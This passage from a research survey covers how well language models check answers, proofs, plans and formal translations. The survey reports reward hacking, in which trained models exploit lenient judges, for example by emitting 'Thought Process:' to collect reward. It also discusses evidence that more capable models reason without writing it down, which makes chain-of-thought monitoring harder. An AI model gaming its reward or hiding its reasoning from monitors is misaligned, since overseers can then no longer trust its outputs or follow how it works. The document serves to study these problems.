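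Song and colleagues' results on Sudoku resemble GPT-4's on network colouring. Large Sudokus are hard to solve but easy to check, yet even on small four-by-four puzzles, only the largest of the four Qwen2 models benefited from filtering its answers through self-verification. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to about 26%. They suggest that models have seen many checked mathematics solutions in training but few checked Sudokus, and that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning.

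A larger comparison by Lu and colleagues was less encouraging. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, with each model judging its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and verification by a model from another family gave the largest. Better solvers didn't gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

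Similarity between the solver and the verifier seems to be part of the reason. Across pairs of different models, a verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions resembled each other. In two Qwen families, training models to reason made them accept their own wrong answers more often, but made them more useful as verifiers for other families.

Lu and colleagues reconcile their results with Song's by pointing out that newer models often check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, a second look will find few more. On this view, a small verifier gain may mean that the solver's accuracy already includes the benefit of checking.

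The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases doesn't show that the checks worked. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer. They also found that learning to solve problems can make a model worse at checking. In a model with three billion parameters, checking accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.2%.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Song found steady growth in the relative gap but not in the absolute one, and Lu's verifier gain is absolute. Suppose filtering raises a weak model from 30% to 40% and a strong one from 90% to 92%. If all questions are equally hard, the weak model has the larger absolute gain, 10 points against 2, but the strong model has the larger relative gain, because its error rate falls by 20%, against 14% for the weak model. Both patterns could therefore hold for the same models.

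### Recognising a fact

The studies agree more closely about which tasks benefit. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on knowledge questions. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point on trivia questions. If a model has learned a wrong date, it will give that date as its answer and then accept it when checking.

Under more controlled conditions, Davidson and colleagues found that models could check facts more easily than state them. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact and to judge correct and incorrect versions of it. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall more than recognition.

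The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 when Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the right value for the least documented facts. They could recognise but not state it for somewhat better documented facts, and could do both when a fact was documented well enough.

This is compatible with the result on trivia, because Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson's judged answers supplied to them. A model may easily reject a wrong answer that it would never have given, so success on supplied answers doesn't show that it can catch its own mistakes.

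Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a changed fact stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. A model used as a verifier could therefore approve outdated information that it would no longer produce.

### Picking one answer out of eight

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested self-selection on competition mathematics with more recent models. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) and chose a correct one on 36 (41.9%), so it failed to choose a correct answer on 11 problems where it had written one.

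Jain reports that this recovered 36% of the possible improvement. If the starting point is the accuracy of a single answer, that accuracy would be about 35%. The model therefore chose better than random, but far from perfectly. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%.

Jain concludes that the shortfall grows as models become better at solving, because the stronger of the two models had the larger absolute gap, but two models can't establish a trend. The shortfall is also measured against a perfect judge, so any verifier that makes mistakes will have one. The result shows that models miss many correct answers when choosing among their own, but not that choosing is harder than solving.

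Replacing the judge with a stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and using a weaker judge lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, that is a gain of three problems and a loss of two. These results are consistent with Lu's on verifiers from other model families but add little evidence.

Small models still have the problem that Huang and colleagues found in 2023. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six recent open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on GSM8K, and a simple self-check improved none of them. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B fell by 15.5 points, although some of the other drops were small enough to be due to chance. An outside verifier wasn't always reliable either. Gemini 3 Flash accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of the Gemma models.

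Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, help explain why a capable verifier can add so little. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Verifiers recognised correct answers more often on easy problems. Their success at rejecting wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them, as stronger models made mistakes that were harder to detect. Using a better model to both solve and check therefore improves the checking but also makes the errors harder to find. When the answers came from strong models, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

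### Training and more computation

Supporters of self-verification reply that these tests mostly use untrained judges and only a few checks. Zhao's thousands of checks per question and DeepSeekMath-V2's trained proof grader both did much better than asking a model once to review an answer.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a verifier at ByteDance, rewarding it for correct verdicts on mathematics solutions. They left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, because the verifier could otherwise have learned to judge solutions by how easy the problem looked, without looking for errors. Its accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and voting over 64 checks raised it to about 97.5%. On the 2025 AIME, which they hadn't used to choose the final version of the verifier, voting reached 96.0%.

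Shi and Jin then used the verifier to choose among another model's answers to the 2025 AIME. That model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the computation, and to 83.3% with even more. Some of the verifier's mistakes persisted no matter how many times it checked. On one problem that the other model solved in 67% of its attempts, the verifier misjudged 17 of 64 solutions. So how hard a problem is to solve doesn't fully determine how hard its solutions are to check.

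Results from Wu and Raghunathan also suggest that checking is partly a separate skill from solving. On the easier of their two sets of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 21.7% with a trained verifier a fifth its size, about the same as with an untrained verifier its own size (20.6%). With a trained verifier half its size, it scored 26.4%, close to the 27.4% it scored with a trained verifier its own size.

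Wu and Raghunathan also measured the value of the comments separately from that of the verdict. They told the writer truthfully whether each solution was correct and varied only the explanation. Comments from an untrained verifier added 5.2 points over simply saying that the solution seemed to be wrong, and training the verifier added another 3.2. A model's feedback can therefore help, even though GPT-4's criticisms of its own answers to number puzzles were harmful.

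A model's verdicts can also help to train it. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained models to prefer solutions that the models themselves had judged correct over ones judged wrong, then compared the results with training on true labels.

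| Puzzles solved (%) | Before training | Best result with the model's own verdicts | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | not given here | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Training on the larger model's verdicts worked nearly as well as training with an answer key. A model with one billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, probably because its verdicts were too unreliable. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports a similar benefit on mathematics. Qwen3-4B gained 10 points on the 2026 AIME after training on its own solutions, and it did best with the most candidate solutions and the strictest self-checking.

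Checking uses computation that could go to generating more solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares the two uses on the MATH benchmark with a small Llama model. With the same number of solutions, a trained verifier that checked each one 32 times was more accurate than a majority vote. But when the computation for checking was included, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote's accuracy. With 128 times as much, it beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. A gain from checking therefore doesn't show that checking is easier than solving unless solving gets the same amount of computation.

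### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would use one model as both solver and verifier, with the same number of tokens for each role. It would also include a condition in which the model solves the problem again and the system accepts a candidate solution if the new answer matches it. If ordinary checking does no better than this, the model gains nothing from having a solution to inspect.

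Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and two of its wrong answers agree a quarter of the time. If the model solves the problem again, its new answer will match 60% of correct candidates and 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, of wrong ones. A match therefore multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 6. Checking is usefully easier than solving only if a check's approval multiplies those odds by more than 6 when the check uses the same number of tokens.

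Sudokus with a single solution would make good test problems because researchers can vary their size. Matrix multiplication would make a good comparison because checking a product entry by entry takes as much work as computing it. If the complexity argument applies to language models, the advantage of checking over solving again should grow with the size of the Sudoku but not with the size of the matrices. Running each test with and without written checking instructions would show whether the model can find the short checking procedure by itself.

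Each problem should have equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, so that the verifier can't score well just by estimating the problem's difficulty. Half the candidates should come from another model with similar accuracy. If the verifier accepts more of its own wrong answers than of the other model's, the problem is that it makes the same mistakes in checking as in solving, rather than a general weakness at checking.

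The wrong solutions used to test a verifier also need to be prepared carefully. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* describes a test of whether a small base model could judge reasoning better than it could produce it, using 51 AIME problems the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The model failed every criterion the researchers had set in advance. They then extended the claim to models with up to 72 billion parameters, using solutions with corrupted reasoning. A reviewer noticed that these solutions still showed the original final answer, so the measure could not show whether the models had detected the bad reasoning. Corrected tests found that they had, at least in part, but the small model's original failure still stood.

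## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning was correct?

A program that checks a final answer against an answer key has to find the answer in the model's response (*extraction*) and then decide whether it means the same as the answer in the key (*equivalence testing*). Either step can fail even when the answer is correct.

### Matching an answer to a key

If the answer key has 1/2, a program that only compares text will reject 0.5. *Rule-based matchers* therefore standardise both answers first, for example by removing spaces and converting fractions, but no list of rules covers every way of writing an answer. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that such matchers can reject, such as "f(x)=2x" when the key has "f(x) = 2 x", or (3, ∞) when the key has (3, +∞). In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), a matcher accepted 247 of 248 correct forms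 but rejected 90 − (25)/(2)π because the fraction was in a different notation in the key.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest scores came from different settings of the same software library, and these settings disagreed on half the cases. With the library's default setting, changes to spaces and punctuation, such as adding a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Real models don't produce these variants as often as the test did, so the figures aren't error rates for ordinary use.

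For real responses, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based matchers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a set of harder problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. Rule-based matchers do worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct, from a range of subjects. A rule-based matcher agreed with Gemini on only 22.2% of them, and a trained language model agreed on 78.7%.

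Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four matchers ignored differences of up to 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the key had 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller.

A *model-based matcher* is a language model that compares the candidate's answer with the key and decides whether they agree. It handles unusual notation better than a rule-based matcher but tends to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on MATH problems in which a model-based matcher accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule-based one accepted none. Newer results can be much better. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b judged 114 constructed cases and made one mistake, accepting an empty answer. But most of the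 66 wrong answers in that test were empty or plainly different from the key, and models' real mistakes can be harder to spot.

False acceptances do more damage in training, where models learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". A safer design applies the rules first and uses a language model to check only the answers the rules reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that this raised the trained model's average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%. But when they used a matcher trained specifically for this task, the model learned to exploit it.

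### When two errors cancel

Even a perfect matcher judges only the answer. Suppose a fence is 30 metres long, with a post at each end and one every 5 metres in between, and the question is how many posts it has. A model writes:

1. The number of posts is 30 / 5.
2. 30 / 5 = 7.

The correct answer is 7, but step 1 gives the number of gaps, which is one less than the number of posts, and step 2 should give 6. These errors don't matter to someone who only wants to buy posts for this fence. But anyone who applies the same method to a 40-metre fence, with correct arithmetic, will get 8 posts instead of 9.

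A correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when flawed reasoning can easily reach the same answer. Suppose 40 out of 100 solutions are sound and 60 are flawed. If the flawed solutions to a four-option question end in a random choice, about 15 of them will also be correct, so only 40 of the 55 correct answers (73%) will come from sound reasoning. A random guess is almost never correct on the AIME, but flawed solutions aren't random guesses. In the competition problems that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues studied, models sometimes reached correct answers by testing cases instead of giving the argument the problem needed.

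### Replaying the steps of a search

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because written reasoning is usually too imprecise for a program to check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models to write steps with an exact meaning. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and their steps imitated *A\**, a standard search algorithm.

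For each cell it reaches, A\* records *g*, the number of moves from the start, and *h*, an estimate of the number of moves remaining that ignores walls. The algorithm keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has explored, and always continues from the open cell with the smallest *g* + *h*. It writes a "create" line when it adds a cell to the open list and a "close" line when it moves one to the closed list. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the free cell (1, 4) is one move from the start (*g* = 1) and at least two from the goal (*h* = 2), so the line is "create 1 4 c1 c2".

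The main training sets each contained 500,000 mazes, with the steps of the search and the resulting path. Given a new maze, a trained model wrote search steps and then a path. A validator replayed the steps while keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejected them if, for example, they entered a wall, closed a cell that was not on the open list, or led to a different path from the one the model gave. A separate check followed the path to see whether it reached the goal.

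Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on shuffled data to test whether the content of the steps mattered. Each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the search steps from another maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Share of correct paths with valid steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, paths only | 10.0 | – |
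| Mazes without loops, A\* steps | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Mazes without loops, steps from other mazes | 83.3 | 0 |
| Randomly placed walls, A\* steps | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Randomly placed walls, steps from other mazes | 89.1 | 0 |

Correct paths nearly always came with valid steps on mazes without loops, but almost one in five lacked them on mazes with randomly placed walls. The link also weakened on longer searches. In a smaller experiment, the share of correct paths with valid steps fell from 87.9% on mazes like those in training to 51.8% on the hardest ones.

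Some of this drop occurs because the validator rejects a whole search if one line is wrong. Each line takes about five tokens, so the hardest searches run to at least 800 lines, and an error rate of 0.1% per line would invalidate more than half of them. An invalid search may therefore be almost entirely correct.

The results for models trained on steps from other mazes are harder to dismiss, because these models never wrote a valid search yet did as well as or better than the models trained on real A\* steps, and far better than the one trained on paths alone. As the share of training mazes with wrong steps grew, accuracy fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent steps matter more than correct ones.

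They then continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. For the model trained on A\* steps and randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the corresponding model on mazes without loops, accuracy rose by about ten points and the steps stayed about as valid as before. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore make the written steps less reliable, but it doesn't always.

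### A different result in arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test with computer-generated school mathematics. A program checks whether each step uses the right quantities, so it can catch a step that gets the right number from the wrong source. In one problem, the number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and both are 21. A model that adds up a manatee's organs using the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands gets the right total through reasoning that makes no sense.

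The model had trained only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid steps, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. About half of these invalid solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing them with the problem. Most of the others were too garbled for the program to read.

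Irrelevant steps did not help here. Models trained on steps from other problems correctly answered 81.7% of problems of the trained length, compared with 87.6% for a model trained to give only the answer and almost 100% for one trained on the proper steps. The finding about mazes therefore does not hold for all written reasoning. Both studies relied mainly on very small models trained from scratch for one task. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after further training Qwen3-8B on mazes, but that model is also far less capable than frontier models.

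### Checking the steps themselves

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. OpenAI researchers popularized process reward models in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people labelled individual steps of solutions to MATH problems. One way to find an error with such a model is to set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it. If three steps score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.85 and the threshold is 0.5, this method places the first error at step 2.

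These scores have known weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in the 2023 collection are wrong. They also describe a model trained to score well with a process reward model. Rewording that model's solutions removed 43% of its gain in reward, because much of the improvement had been in style.

Several benchmarks test whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes two of them, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, and distinguishes three mistakes a verifier can make. In the fence example, the first wrong step is step 1. A verifier that accepts the whole solution is *under-critical*. One that names step 2 has found a real error but not the first one. A verifier that objects to any step of a correct solution is *over-critical*.

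*Hard2Verify* (2025) also scores verdicts on every step and, more forgivingly, on the solution as a whole.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, used whole-proof scores. Among the models tested, weak and strong verifiers accepted similar shares of correct proofs but differed greatly in how many faulty ones they caught. On 1,000 graded proofs at International Mathematical Olympiad level, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs when it read each proof once. Its overall score implies that it caught about 66% of the faulty ones.

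They improved this by having the model read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as it found an error in any reading. GPT-5-mini then caught 81.6% of the faulty proofs and accepted 85.0% of the correct ones. Majority voting over repeated readings barely helped, because the model misses a subtle error in most readings, and these outvote the one in which it found the error.

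Some of the remaining apparent mistakes came from errors in the benchmark's human grading. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that the human graders had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed, and in another nine, a minor one. The other two objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the strongest verifiers, benchmark scores now partly measure the quality of the human grading.

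### A true step that leads nowhere

Looking for the first error makes sense for a proof, where later steps build on earlier ones. It suits a search less well, because a model may try something, see that it fails and go back. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, label each intermediate state in a number game by whether it can still lead to the target without backtracking.

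Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13. Multiplying 2 by 3 leaves 6 and 7, which add up to 13. Adding 3 and 7 leaves 2 and 10, which can make 12, 8, 20 or 5 but not 13. A checker that tests only the arithmetic would pass both moves, because 3 + 7 = 10 is correct even though 13 can't be reached from there.

The label can also show that a model gave up too early. In an example from the paper's training data, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The written search multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, goes back, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75. But 425 was still within reach after the first move:

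450 − 50 / (3 − 10/10) = 425.

Nwadike and colleagues trained a small model, with three million parameters, on such searches. From the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could predict whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be right. Near the end of a search, the classifier scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. But when the researchers pushed the model's activity in the direction associated with correctness, its answers did not consistently improve. The signal might still be useful to a verifier, which only has to detect mistakes.

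### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Models can increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps, which is a further difficulty for checks on written steps. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models whose pretraining has made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. The researchers expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with pretraining and calls on all frontier labs to publish their own figures.

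Unwritten reasoning doesn't make a proof check less reliable, because a complete proof is valid or invalid however the model found it. But it is a problem for someone who reads the steps to learn how the model reached its answer. If the model did most of its reasoning before writing anything, the steps may form a sound argument and still leave out what produced the answer.

### Who needs sound steps

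Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the steps don't need to be meaningful when performance is the goal, and that in safety-critical settings an outside verifier should check the solution rather than the steps. Their argument is convincing for mazes and for plans that VAL can check, because invalid reasoning doesn't make a correct path or plan any worse.

Huang, Tang and colleagues start from problems that have no such check, including most open-ended mathematics. In a proof, the steps are the result, which is why DeepSeekMath-V2's graders scored the whole argument. A correct yes or no to an open conjecture is worth little without a proof. Someone who wants to reuse a method, as in the 40-metre fence example, also needs the steps to be right.

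These positions mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. They disagree about whether valid steps matter when the answer can be checked. One test would collect a frontier model's correct answers to problems whose steps a program can verify, and separate the answers with valid steps from those with invalid steps. The model would then solve the same problems with different numbers. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, but the model failed more often on new versions of those it had first solved with invalid steps, then checking only the answer would have missed a real weakness. If the failure rates were the same, the case for checking only the answer would be much stronger.

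When there is no answer key, a verifier has to judge an answer by its steps. Researchers can test how well this works by using questions that have a key and hiding it from the verifier. *Theoria* (2026) reports such a test of a system that checks informal reasoning on difficult exam questions. Of the 105 answers the system certified, 96 matched the key, and the other nine were based on defensible readings of the question. Of the answers it declined to certify, only 42.5% were wrong, so it also turned down many correct ones. Comparing answers with the key can't detect a wrong argument that ends in the right answer, so a fuller test would need experts to read a sample of the certified solutions.

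## Does what was checked match the question and the world?

Programs, solvers and plan validators all check a formal version of the task, which may be wrong, as in the program that used the wrong price for the bagels. The model may either mistranslate the question or translate it correctly into a description that doesn't fit the world.

### A solvable task with the wrong goal

Suppose block b2 stands on b3, while b3 and b1 stand on the table, and a user asks a robot to turn each stack upside down. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, use this task as an example. Block b3 should end up on b2, with b2 and b1 on the table. A model might instead write a goal that puts all three blocks in one tower:

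```
Intended: (and (on b3 b2) (on-table b2) (on-table b1))
Written:  (and (on b3 b2) (on b2 b1))
```

The written goal is valid PDDL, a planner can reach it in four actions, and VAL will accept the plan. The right plan also takes four actions and differs only in the second, where the robot puts b2 on the table instead of on b1.

Earlier studies often counted a translation as correct if a planner could solve it, so a solvable task with no connection to the request would pass. Zuo and colleagues instead compare each translation with a reference. Comparing the text isn't enough, because the same goal can be written in many ways. The full description of the goal above lists six facts, including that the robot's arm is empty and that b3 is clear, but these follow from the three facts already given. Their algorithm turns each task into a network linking facts to objects, adds every fact that must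 hold once the goal is reached, and tests whether the two networks match. For a request such as "make a tower of height 3", which names no blocks, it accepts any choice of blocks.

Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. So about 26% of the solvable translations described the right task. Google's Gemma 2 27B did best, with 34.2% correct after training on the benchmark's own examples.

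Dantas and colleagues cite a range with these two results as its ends when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. The range describes two models from 2024. It also overstates how often models got the goal wrong, because many errors were technical. Models often added object types that the supplied domain file didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored these types.

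Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, using 1,000 solvable tasks from 13 domains in NL-PDDL-Bench. They trained small open models on example translations, then added a loop in which the model repairs its translation using error messages from a validator and a planner. The last column shows how often the planner's solution to the translated task resembled its solution to the reference task.

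| % | Well-formed | Solvable, of those well-formed | Similar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 76.3 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| After training | 85.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| With planner feedback as well | 84.9 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 69.9 | 37.5 | 38.3 |
| After training | 66.9 | 29.7 | 30.5 |
| With planner feedback as well | 79.0 | 37.6 | 38.4 |

Training greatly improved the Llama model but made GPT-OSS-20B worse. The exact figures need caution because they are inconsistent with the paper's definitions. By those definitions, the planner solved about 69% (84.9% × 80.7%) of the final Llama model's tasks, so the plans couldn't have been similar on the reported 81.2%.

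Similar plans are weaker evidence of a correct translation than Planetarium's test, because a translation that leaves out part of the goal can lead to the same plan by chance. The descriptions also came from fixed templates, so the models never had to interpret a vague request.

The repair loop could also introduce errors. In one example, a model describes a delivery task correctly except that it omits a road between two places, so the truck can't move. The planner's feedback leads the model to add the road, which is right if the request mentioned it. But if the road is really closed, the task has no solution, and a loop designed to produce solvable tasks would push the model to invent a road. The benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because all its test tasks had solutions.

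### Misstated theorems

A proof checker has the same limit. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum. The first version is faithful. The second is false because it omits the condition that the set isn't empty, and an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. The third is trivially true because its two points *x* and *y* can be the same point. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the translations changed the meaning.

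A false statement mostly wastes effort, because nobody can prove it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in a popular benchmark, caused by errors such as missing brackets. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it and the user will believe the original theorem is proved.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and their later versions. Many of the faults they describe come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0. One problem concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence, and its Lean translation assumed that no smaller natural number was a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every sequence trivially repeats after 0 steps, so the assumptions contradicted one another and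 any conclusion could be proved from them.

Sometimes a translation faithfully reproduces an error in the source. One benchmark problem asks for the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. With *u* = *y* − 2*x*, the equation becomes *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, and its solutions satisfy *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source had swapped *u* and *x*. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, also traces some misstatements to typos that spread through the literature and to experts' unwritten conventions.

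*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models misstate theorems when translating them into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. The study accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but accepted translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers found real errors in 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected.

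Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without tools. A further review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations, so most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes. That review covered only rejected translations, and one of the two models that did it, Claude Opus 5.5, had written many of them. Still, frontier models now seem to misstate few textbook theorems, though research-level statements may be harder.

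Lean's error messages help less than the compilation rate suggests. They accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiled translations, but nearly half of that gain failed the faithfulness check. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, shows how this can happen. In one example, a student forgets to transpose a matrix, so the sizes don't fit in a multiplication and Lean won't compile the step as written. The system revises its translation until it compiles, which corrects the student's mistake despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Translations were less reliable for incorrect steps, which are the ones a proof checker needs to catch. Experts judged 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be translated unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

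### How much the remedies catch

**Back-translation** turns the formal version into ordinary language so that the user can compare it with the original, as Lee and colleagues' planning assistant does. In *LeanSide*, only 4 of the 40 unfaithful cases involved an error in the back-translation. In most of the others, a careful reader could have spotted the problem by comparing the two texts. But these figures don't show how many readers would notice a missing "not empty" or a changed matrix.

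**Model judges** do the comparison automatically. Zhang and colleagues tested their two judges on 59 translations by Aristotle, a mathematical system from the company Harmonic. The combined check, which includes compilation, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). Six of the translations hadn't compiled, so the judges had no part in rejecting them. Of the six mistranslations that did compile, the judges caught four. Six is a very small sample, but the result suggests that overall agreement is a poor guide to the false acceptance rate.

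**Human review** is the usual standard, but reviewers also disagree. In the same test, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In one dispute, two reviewers rejected and one accepted a Lean translation of a theorem about a map that preserves group structure. The translation didn't state this property separately because the map's type already guaranteed it.

**Comparing independent formalisations** means translating the same statement several times and having a program try to prove that the translations imply each other. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 expert-approved translations with 183 other accepted ones. The program proved 113 of the pairs equivalent, including 67 that were written differently. It couldn't determine whether the other 70 were equivalent.

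A proof of equivalence shows only that two translations have the same meaning, and both may contain the same misreading. The proofs were more informative in this test because a person had already approved one translation in each pair. Equivalence proofs can also reveal inconsistent grading. Lean proved the two translations equivalent in nine pairs where the judge had graded them differently.

**Automatic fault finders** look for known kinds of mistake. The ones by Ammanamanchi and colleagues search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, and subtractions or divisions that might trigger Lean's special conventions. They raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, 398 of them with a formal proof that something was wrong. These counts aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are false alarms. The tools also can't detect when a true,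 meaningful theorem doesn't state the intended problem.

The remedies therefore miss different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. They also take little work compared with checking a proof by hand, because reviewers need to check only the statement and its definitions. For example, the Lean community didn't have to read 17 million lines to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly.

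### When the world differs from the model

Even with a perfect translation, a plan can pass the check and fail in the world because the domain model lacks a relevant fact. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, gives the example of a cabinet door that looks accessible but is jammed. If the model has no fact for "jammed", the action "open the cabinet" meets all its preconditions and the plan passes. The same happens if an object is too heavy for the robot and the model doesn't record weights.

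A fact can also be out of date. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory robot that remembers that a station holds one part of the type it needs. Someone restocks the station while the robot is elsewhere, so there are two identical parts when it returns. A plan to fetch "the part" was valid for the remembered state but is now ambiguous.

Kim and colleagues also warn that a plan can obey a safety rule for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot must stop whenever its camera detects a person. If something covers the camera, it detects no one, so the robot can move next to people without breaking the rule.

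### Task-level and motion-level feasibility

A step in a robot's plan, such as "pick up the cup", may be physically impossible. Checking it means finding a grip on the cup, joint angles that put the hand there, and a path on which the arm hits nothing. A plan validator only checks whether the list of facts includes something like "the cup is reachable".

Developers usually keep task-level and motion-level checks separate because they solve different kinds of problem. A task-level validator works with a list of facts that are true or false, and it can go through a long plan almost instantly. Motion-level checking works with continuous positions and angles, and the result depends on the particular robot and the exact layout of the room. Running the task-level check first avoids computing arm movements for a plan that leaves out a necessary step, such as opening the fridge.

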